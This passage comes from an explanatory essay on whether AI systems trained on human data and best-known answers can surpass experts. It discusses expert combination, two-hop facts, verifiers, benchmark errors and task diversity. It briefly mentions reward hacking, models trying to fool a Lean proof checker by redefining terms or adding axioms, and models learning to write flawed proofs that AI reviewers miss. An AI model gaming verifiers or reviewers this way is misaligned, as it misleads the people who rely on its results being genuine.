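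If one expert is the best everywhere, this simple rule just reproduces that expert. Cheng and colleagues therefore preferred a version that looks one step ahead. It picks the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected maxₖ Vᵏ in the next state, and it can improve even on a single expert. Neither version always finds the best combination. In one of their examples, an expert who always goes left and one who always goes right each earn a half. Switching once earns three quarters and switching twice earns 1, but the experts' values at the start are equal and don't reflect these higher rewards.

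Both rules require knowing how well each expert would do from each state, which copying the experts' actions doesn't reveal. Cheng and colleagues had their learner start a task, hand over to a randomly chosen expert at a random moment, and record the reward. They attribute the improvement to using rewards, which ordinary copying doesn't do. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) adapted the method to balance copying the combined policy against the learner's own exploration. The experts also need some competence, because switching between people who act at random gains nothing.

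Most text on the internet has no reward attached, but a benchmark with a verifier provides one for at least the finished answers, so the same idea could improve a best-known answer. For example, someone might join the first half of one delivery route to the second half of another and check whether the combined route is shorter.

### Combining facts that no one person knows

Cunningham's third mechanism, interpolation, covers questions that nobody in the data could answer, whereas in the earlier cases someone always knew the right answer or the right next step. For example, suppose two people know that three hidden numbers add up to 8. One also knows that the total is 4 if the second number is subtracted instead of added, and the other knows that it is 6 if the third is subtracted instead. Neither can work out the total if both are subtracted, because one can work out that the second number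 is 2 but doesn't know the third, while the other can work out that the third is 1 but doesn't know the second. Anyone who knows what both people know can calculate the answer as 4 + 6 − 8 = 2.

In 2023, Cunningham had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could. His closest examples were tasks such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about one episode of a television show. He also thought a model might be able to translate between two languages when no one person speaks both, but he knew of no test of this.

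Abreu and colleagues ran a controlled test in their artificial world using what they call two-hop questions, which take two linked facts to answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that founder was born, and the model had to say where the company's founder was born. The training data contained six million paragraphs of single facts, all true in this experiment, and up to 80,000 two-hop facts for which one expert knew both parts. The test used only pairs in which no single expert knew both facts.

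The model, a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights, had learned the single facts almost perfectly but got only 34 per cent of the two-hop questions right. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, got 20 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples in the training data, so variety in how facts were combined mattered most. Rewording the single facts in more ways raised accuracy slightly, to 37 per cent, while rewording the two-hop examples made no difference.

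Accuracy rose much more, to over 60 per cent, when the model could write out the intermediate step, naming the founder before the town. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into one of choosing the right expert, because each written step is a fact that somebody knew. Models such as R1 also write out their reasoning, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to them, though the model in this experiment was tiny by present standards.

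A system that had learned every best-known answer might therefore still fail to combine them. Its developers would have to include training tasks that require combining answers, or train it to work in steps.

### Patterns people missed and judgments they can't explain

Cunningham's fourth mechanism is better priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about which patterns are likely. He imagines astronomers who record the sky for years without noticing a cycle in their observations. A model with different priors might find the cycle and predict future observations better than they could. Its training data would have to include the observations themselves, because a model trained only on text repeating the astronomers' theory would learn that theory. Cunningham had found no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

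The fifth mechanism, tacit knowledge, relies on people often being better at judging something than at making it. Someone can tell that a picture is beautiful without being able to paint one or say what makes it so. If a model learns to predict such judgments, a computer can search for a picture or a text that the model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way, though the search can end in reward hacking. Cunningham cites a study in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on their judgments to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He adds that the writers may not have been aiming for what the judges were told to look for, so this figure may overstate the model's advantage.

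Cunningham thinks a system needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to beat the best answer people gave to each question. The first pair of guesses about the hill is an exception, because averaging them was enough to beat the better guess.

### Whether predicting people takes more than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that there is no reason for training on human text to stop at human ability. He asked whether predicting the next word of everything on the internet would require no more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The person who wrote "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply 83 by 97, but anyone predicting the line from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factorise it, which is harder.

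A later example comes from *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It imagines an AI trained on everything written up to 1601, which then has to predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe only had to record what he saw, and he never discovered the laws of planetary motion. But an AI that worked out those laws would predict his notes better, so training would reinforce the parts of the AI that helped it do so.

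Both examples show that an imitator's loss can keep falling after the imitator has surpassed the people it imitates, so human data doesn't set a strict ceiling on ability. Training won't necessarily get the loss that low, though. If the primes in the list had 300 digits each, the person making the list could still multiply them instantly on a computer, but no known method could factorise the product in a reasonable time on today's computers. Predicting the primes would still require factorising the product, so the model would keep getting those lines wrong.

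People also face tasks where there is always room to improve. Better predictions of next month's weather would always be useful, but that alone has not made anyone a perfect forecaster. How good a learner becomes depends on its design, its data and how well the training method can find a solution.

A model may also find an easier way to lower its loss. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Such a model can predict the next point on a familiar orbit without learning a law that would work for a new one. Because the loss is an average over all the text, a skill that would help on only a few lines, such as factorising, has little influence on training.

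If Anyone Builds It accepts the distinction. It claims only that prediction is enough in principle, and leaves open whether modern designs, training methods and data are enough in practice. It offers one real case, AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and then beat the best human players. But AlphaGo also trained by playing against itself, and Cunningham says self-play isn't imitation, because the computer learns from the result of the game. A note on the page mentions novel mathematics by recent AI systems, but reinforcement learning helped to train those systems too, so their successes don't show what prediction alone can do.

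Text may also contain too little information. Yudkowsky describes a person's text as the shadow of their thoughts, which a model has to reconstruct to predict the next word. In a forum comment, Blake questioned whether a model can recover enough of those thoughts, given how imprecise language is. How much it can recover probably varies by subject. A table of planetary positions contains most of what is needed to find the pattern, while a surgeon's written account of an operation leaves out much of what the surgeon's hands did.

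### Getting the combined knowledge out

Even if a model has learned more than any person knows, it may not use all of it in a given answer, because it learned to continue text as the likely author would. In Cunningham's example, a model that had discovered a planetary cycle unknown to astronomers might still answer "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with an astronomer's mistaken prediction. If it had to complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might give the true position, because that sentence reports an observation.

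People disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Optimists point out that a large model has clearly learned more of Wikipedia, and more programming languages, than any one person. They argue that the model would be unable to combine this knowledge only if it were stored in separate compartments that matched what individual people know, and if further training could not open them. Sceptics reply that there could be a less strange explanation, since some facts might come out only when a question sounds as though a certain kind of person wrote it, so no single prompt would reach everything. One speculative argument for optimism is that the simplest way for a model to represent millions of writers is as a single excellent reasoner plus a record of how each group falls short of it. If so, a little training might be enough to bring out the reasoner.

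The two-hop experiment gives some support to both sides. The model had almost all the facts and usually failed to combine them, so a model can have knowledge that it fails to use. But writing out the steps nearly doubled its accuracy without adding any facts about the world. Where answers can be verified, reinforcement learning should help further, because it rewards the right answer regardless of which author would have given it.

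### The objection that this is only averaging

Some readers of the chess results see surpassing the experts as an old statistical effect. The average guess of an ox's weight at a country fair beats most of the individual guesses, but people don't take this as evidence that the crowd is a superior mind. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* argues that it is not. It describes the chess model as a way to extract the collective knowledge of a group of players, and AI generally as a technology for organising human intelligence. The gains also disappeared with better players, where improving on human play would have mattered most. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, writing that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

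The objection is right about chess and Goldberg's formulas, but it doesn't cover every case. The traveller who changes guides makes a journey that neither guide would have led, and averaging the guides would have been worse than following the better one. When a model correctly names the birthplace of a company's founder by combining separate facts from two experts, none of its sources could have given that answer, so there was nothing to average. One could still object that all the parts came from people. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that human insight is also built out of ordinary parts, and that students surpass their teachers by using what they were taught faster, more reliably or in new combinations.

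That reply works best when the parts are general methods, such as checking a proof or trying a simpler case first, because a student can apply those to problems the teacher never saw. It works less well for separate facts, and the two-hop experiment, the most direct evidence here, involved only facts. The experiment shows that a model can, with difficulty, make short combinations of things people knew.

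Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a system learns to do something that none of its sources could do and that doesn't simply follow from combining their knowledge. Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses is an example. He worked from Brahe's observations, but other people's answers didn't include the ellipse, and he could tell it was right only because it fitted the positions of Mars.

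## Best-known answers as targets to copy and as scores to beat

How developers use the best-known answers determines whether training will favour a better answer that a system finds. They can use a best-known answer as a target for the system to reproduce, as a key for marking the system's own attempts, or as a record to beat. To use it as a record, they also need a verifier that can decide whether a new answer is better than the old one. Kepler, for example, could tell that his answer was better than everyone else's because he could check it against Brahe's observations.

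While the system's answers are worse than the best-known one, all three uses push it in roughly the same direction, but they differ once it finds a better answer.

### What happens to a better answer

Suppose a van has to visit four villages at the corners of a rectangle, 4 kilometres by 3, and return to where it started. There are three possible round trips. The trip round the edge is 14 kilometres long. The other two each use both 5-kilometre diagonals, and are 16 kilometres long with the short sides or 18 with the long sides. Suppose nobody has noticed the trip round the edge, so the best-known answer is 16 kilometres. Missing the shortest trip would be absurd with four villages, but it is quite likely with ten thousand towns.

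In four attempts at the problem, a model produces the 14-kilometre trip once, the 16-kilometre trip twice and the 18-kilometre trip once. The table shows how different kinds of training would change the model. The numbers are advantages from DeepSeek-AI's formula, so training would make a trip with a positive number more likely and one with a negative number less likely.

| | 14 km | 16 km (best known) | 18 km |
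|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best-known trip | less likely | more likely | less likely |
| Marking attempts against the key | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rewarding only trips that beat the record | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Rewarding trips for being short | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

A model trained to copy the best-known trip starts by giving it a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. The loss falls only if that probability rises, and the increase must come from the other two trips. Copying therefore makes both the shortest and the longest trip less likely.

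Marking trips against the key has the same effect. A trip scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, so the 14-kilometre trip counts as a mistake.

A verifier that adds up the kilometres and rewards shorter trips ranks all three trips correctly, without needing the shortest route or even the record. If only trips that beat the record are rewarded, training still favours the 14-kilometre trip, but the old record earns no more than the worst trip. If no attempt beats the record, the model learns nothing. This makes the rule less of a problem for a competition than for a training run. *SqueezeBench* (2026), a paper on testing mathematical ability, cites FrontierShift, a collection of 167 open problems, which accepts only submissions that beat the current record.

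### Copying a chess engine

In chess, we can measure how close a copier comes to its source. The engine Stockfish plays far better than any person and chooses its moves by searching huge numbers of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the engine's estimates well enough to play without searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken the engine more than 24 years to make one at a time.

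The largest network had 270 million weights. Given a position and a move, it learned to predict the engine's estimate, and during a game it played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a grandmaster's level. Almost every game soon reaches positions not in the training data, so memorization can't explain the rating.

The network still fell well short of Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the network reached a rating of 2299, while Stockfish reached 2711 with the same thinking time it had used to produce the training data. A player rated 412 points below an opponent should expect to score about 9 per cent against them. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish.

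The targets recorded every forced win as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten. In winning positions, the network therefore rated several moves as equally good, switched between plans and sometimes failed to win. To get round this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five all looked certain to win, so the rating against people partly reflects Stockfish's choices.

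A single best-known answer contains even less information than these estimates. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network to copy only the engine's preferred move, it solved 66 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 83 per cent for one that learned an estimate for every legal move. A further test suggested that the gap was mostly due to the amount of training data, since each position has one preferred move but around thirty legal ones.

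Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to take a system much beyond its source. They regard that as a safety advantage, because it limits the unexpected abilities the method could produce.

Other chess networks have learned by playing against themselves, using the result of each game as the training signal. The best network from Leela Chess Zero, one such project, reached a rating of 2418 without searching in the same tournament, about 120 points above the copier. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design and Leela's also sees earlier moves. AlphaZero's self-trained networks, which are about a tenth of the copier's size, did worse than the copier when they couldn't search. A newer Leela network also reaches grandmaster level without searching, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

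Go provides a cleaner comparison. In a 2017 paper, DeepMind's researchers described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. A system can therefore get closer to its targets without getting better at the task, even when the targets come from experts.

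### Copying an answer without learning the method

Few fields could supply 15 billion targets. With far fewer, a learner may learn what good answers look like but not how to produce them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found this in weaker language models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The main data set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers.

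Models trained to imitate ChatGPT did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help. Yet when about 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they rated around 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, an imitator copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss such errors.

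Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. A model trained on 6,000 questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT across the board would take a far larger and more varied data set, nearer in size to the data for pre-training. Starting with a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data. A collection of best-known answers that covers every field thinly could therefore produce a system that sounds like an expert in all of them but lacks the expertise.

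These models had at most 13 billion weights and learned from ordinary chat answers, which contained little reasoning. Developers have since had more success with full written reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is 8051, which is 83 times 97. A model that copies only the two factors learns little about how to factorise other numbers. A model could learn more from a solution that rewrites 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The same method shows that 9991 is 97 times 103.

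DeepSeek-AI trained smaller models on R1's written solutions, and one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME. A base model of the same size scored 47 per cent when the company trained it directly with reinforcement learning instead.

Best-known answers usually come without the reasoning that produced them. A table of best-known routes doesn't show how anyone found them, and a published proof leaves out the failed attempts. The specialist who gave the best diagnosis may not be able to explain it fully. For many tasks, then, developers would have to reconstruct the reasoning or let the system find its own.

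### Marking attempts against a key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1-Zero, checks only a model's final answers, for example against a key, and leaves the model to find its own reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) takes the second view, reporting that the solutions models write after such training were already among those their base models could produce. As training went on, the range of problems a model could solve often shrank.

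Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and the second in none. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But if each model gets 100 attempts at each problem and needs to succeed only once, the base model would solve 93 per cent of the problems on average, and the trained model 50 per cent.

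Training on groups of a model's own attempts mainly improves what the model can already do occasionally, because it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If it solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, about 28 per cent of groups of 16 will contain at least one success. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 will.

Others have reported evidence that training can produce new abilities. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia found that after much longer training, a small model solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that such training can take a model "beyond the base model", as its full title puts it. A curriculum presents tasks in a chosen order, usually from easier to harder. Learning from an easy problem may raise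 a model's success rate on a harder one from almost zero to a level where it earns enough rewards to learn from.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so formally the base model can already produce any proof. But nobody could use that ability if it took a trillion attempts. Training that raised the success rate to one in two would formally only make the model more reliable, but in practice it would create a new ability. Rare successes are also hard to interpret when the answer is a short number, because a base model that tries hundreds of times may get some answers right by guessing.

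A system may not need new abilities to outperform every individual person. New abilities matter more for beating the best-known answers, and training on a fixed answer key is not enough for that.

### When the key is wrong

Answer keys written by experts can contain many mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted every problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had reviewed the flagged problems, it released a corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

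Some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers. If every error had made the answer key wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58 per cent on the old version. The 2025 competition and that year's model tests used the uncorrected problems, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences between their scores.

A wrong answer key often does no harm in training. If none of the model's attempts matches the key, they all get no reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A wrong key does harm when the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. For example, if the key to the equation with nested square roots were 0, training would reward careless attempts and penalise careful ones. Models learn from human text, so they probably share many of the mistakes that people make when writing keys.

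The AI-assisted review also shows that a system can be good enough to correct an answer key. Grading the system against that key would have counted its corrections as errors.

### Beating records that a computer can check

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system designed to improve on existing solutions. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a verifier runs and scores the new program, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. The company tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best-known result in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres in eleven dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

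AlphaEvolve's results show that a system can beat best-known answers when it has a good verifier. But the improvements were in the programs it found. AlphaEvolve did not train its language model on the results, so the model was no better at the next problem. To improve the model, developers would have to use the scores as rewards in training.

Problems like the one about spheres are convenient because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems in mathematics instead ask for a proof that something is always true, which leaves no single object for a computer to measure. Even when a computer can check the object, verifiers make mistakes. In July 2026, the organisers of an earlier benchmark of open problems removed two because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. They also estimated that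 between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems had no solution of the required kind.

FrontierMath Erdős instead uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026. He picked problems whose solutions would have deserved publication in a high-level journal if a person had found them. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so the set can include false conjectures.

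A verifier also has to withstand systems that try to fool it. A model could redefine a term to make the statement trivially true, or assume the result as an axiom. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom use rejects both. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof.

In the first official test, five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five. The official run cost roughly 20,000 dollars, and reaching five solutions cost more than 220,000 dollars in all. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but three others in only some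 attempts, so a single failure doesn't show that it can't solve a problem.

These results may understate the model's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are different tasks. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive an established result that the paper could cite.

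By 29 October 2026, others had brought the number of solved problems to 17, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That was a quarter of the problems, within about two months of their selection. Many of the new solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. The total isn't comparable with Astra's score of two, because the outside attempts had no fixed budget.

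Solving an open problem doesn't always require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions often combine known methods, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to decide which kind of solution it is.

The list of unsolved problems can also be out of date. In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found solutions that were already in the literature but missing from Bloom's list, so it had not improved on the best-known answers.

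### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased internal model wrote them, and the release was much larger than any benchmark.

*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 counts as one problem, the success rate is about 9 per cent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

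About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Anyone can check these proofs in Lean without trusting OpenAI or its model. As SiliconANGLE noted about an earlier set of OpenAI results, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

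The other results depend on people to check them, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Reports differ on whether the company or outside experts found it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

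Independent checking has covered only part of the release. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) studied 38 of the 372 groups of results in search of new mathematical methods. It lists several major proofs that it did not check independently, including claims about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers and a case of the Hodge conjecture. Some manuscripts rely on others that nobody has verified, so one mistake could invalidate several results.

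OpenAI's best-known claim is that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. The company published its solution in September with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code doesn't faithfully translate OpenAI's written paper, so it can't guarantee that the written argument is correct. In one step, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

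The same article reports that in late October OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but has not published it, so outsiders can't check the claim.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a more detailed check of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. A checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so they were more reliable than the arguments for them. This matters if developers want to train other models to copy those arguments.

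Using AI reviewers to reward written proofs would also be risky. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a proof after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. A model rewarded by reviewers like these could learn to write proofs with errors they miss.

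## Whether training on many tasks carries over to new ones

An answer key, a record or a verifier can only score tasks that someone has collected. A system's performance on other tasks depends on what it learned from the collected ones, and its score on those doesn't show what it learned.

Suppose developers train a system to decode messages in which every letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, for example, "cat" becomes "fdw". There are 25 possible shifts, but the training messages use only ten of them. Any of three approaches would let the system decode every training message. It could memorise each message with its solution, like the giant table. It could learn ten separate skills, one for each shift. Or it could learn a method that works for any shift, such as comparing a few coded letters with the originals and counting the places between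 them.

A system could score 100 per cent on the training messages by memorising the answers, by learning a separate skill for each of the ten shifts, or by learning a general method. If it had only memorised answers, it would fail on a new message with a shift of 3, one of the ten, but a system that had learned a skill for each shift would decode it. To distinguish ten separate skills from a general method, a test needs a message with a shift that never appeared in training, plus a few decoded letters to work from.

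The general method has limits too. It would fail on a cipher that replaced letters in no regular order, and it would be useless for translating Latin. Success on a held-out task that is similar to the training tasks doesn't guarantee success on one that is very different.

### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising them

Researchers can find out which outcome they got if they design all the tasks themselves. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task had a hidden rule that multiplied each of eight input numbers by a fixed number and added up the results. The researchers then added random noise to the output. The model saw up to 16 examples of a rule and had to predict each output from the examples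 before it. Learning this way from examples in the input, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

Each set of eight multipliers counted as one task. The researchers varied the number of tasks but kept total training at 128 million sequences of examples, so each task got about two million sequences when there were 64 tasks and about 3,900 when there were 32,768. The inputs were new every time, so memorising answers did not help. The model could either memorise the hidden rules, which amounts to one skill per task, or learn a method for working out any rule from examples.

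There is a known best way to do each of these, so Raventós and colleagues could check which one the model's predictions resembled. The ideal memoriser keeps a list of the training rules and gives each a share of the vote that depends on how well it fits the examples so far. If σ² is the variance of the noise, and xⱼ and yⱼ are the inputs and output of example j, rule wᵢ gets a share proportional to

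exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²)

The ideal general method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that ignores the list and estimates the rule from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs of all the examples so far, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix.

The difference is easiest to see with one input instead of eight. Suppose the training rules were "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the new rule is "multiply by 3". The model is given two examples, in which 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6. "Multiply by 2" has a total squared error of 5 on these examples, and "multiply by 5" has 20. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.25, the memoriser puts almost all the weight on "multiply by 2", so it predicts that 3 will become 6. More examples would only increase that weight. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier as 15/5.25, or about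 2.86, and predicts 8.6. The right answer is 9, and the ridge estimate would improve with more examples.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the ideal memoriser, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more practice on the same tasks made the model better at new ones, while somewhat below it, more practice pushed the model back towards memorising. With 32,768 tasks, the model did as well as ridge regression even on rules far from any it had trained on.

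At that point, the model had become good at new tasks by using a solution that scored slightly worse on the training tasks than the ideal memoriser would have. This is awkward for the proposal to train a system until it matches every best-known answer, because here the solution with the lowest possible training loss couldn't handle anything new.

Raventós and colleagues didn't fully explain why training didn't find that solution. They considered whether the model was remembering the rules imprecisely, but an ideal memoriser with blurred rules did worse on new tasks than the model did. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which suggests that a model with more capacity to memorise may need a greater variety of tasks before it stops memorising.

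The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the number of possible rules grew exponentially. A model may therefore need to see only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. But every new task in the experiment was a weighted sum, so it was more like a new shift than a new type of cipher.

### From digits to clothes

An earlier experiment tested whether learning carries over to different material. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by mixing up the pixels with a random formula and shuffling the labels. The correct label for a scrambled 7 might be 2 in one task and 5 in another. The model saw a series of scrambled pictures with their labels and had to label the next picture.

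The researchers measured how much accuracy rose between the first picture in a series and the last. They did this for tasks from the training set, for new scramblings of the digits, and for scrambled pictures of clothes from a collection called Fashion-MNIST. The results fell into three phases as the number of training tasks grew:

- With few tasks, accuracy didn't rise during a series. The model had memorised the tasks and had nothing to learn from the examples.
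- With more tasks, accuracy rose, but only on tasks from training. The model was using the examples to recognise which known task it faced.
- With many tasks, accuracy also rose on new scramblings and on clothes. Reaching this phase took at least 8,192 tasks.

The next table shows how well a model trained only on digits labelled a picture after seeing 99 examples. It also shows the results for a network that learned from the same examples by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Each collection has ten labels, so random guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time.

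| Pictures | Model trained on many digit tasks | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% |
| Clothes | 62% | 51% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19% | 15% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 15% | 10% |

The model had learned a learning method that worked better than gradient descent on material it had never seen. It still did poorly on photographs, which are hard to learn to classify from 99 examples without knowing what photographs look like. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the pictures through a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on the animals and vehicles rose to about 45 per cent. Learning quickly in a new field may therefore require some relevant knowledge as well as a general method, and a broad collection of tasks could supply both.

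Adding tasks didn't help every type of network. A simpler network that saw one picture at a time could fit more tasks if it was larger, but it never learned to do new ones because it had no way to use examples. Even the transformer made little progress for about 35,000 training steps before its loss suddenly dropped, so anyone who stopped early would have concluded that the method didn't work. The delay disappeared when the researchers used the same arrangement of labels for part of the training data, which gave the model something easy to memorise first.

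We can't infer from either threshold how many tasks a general system would need. In both experiments, a computer generated thousands of variants from one template, so a single method could solve them all. A collection drawn from law, medicine and algebra might contain far more tasks with much less in common. The models also got examples of each new task, whereas exam questions usually come without any.

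### Early attempts with real tasks

By the early 2020s, researchers were also training large models on hundreds of existing tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including video games, robot control and describing pictures. Gato came close to the proposal to copy the best performer at everything, because for the control tasks it mostly learned to copy recordings of expert programs, each trained for its own task.

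Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 training tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. One set of weights could therefore hold hundreds of skills, though often at well below expert level. To teach it new tasks, the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, so its main results are better evidence that it learned many separate skills than that it learned a general method.

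Two language projects from the year before had tested held-out tasks more directly. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) grouped language data sets by type and fine-tuned a model called FLAN on every type except the one being tested. For example, FLAN had to judge whether one sentence followed from another without any fine-tuning on that kind of judgement. FLAN did substantially better than the same model before fine-tuning. It also beat GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, on 20 of 25 data sets when neither received worked examples. Fine-tuning on more types of task improved results on the held-out types, but only sufficiently large models benefited.

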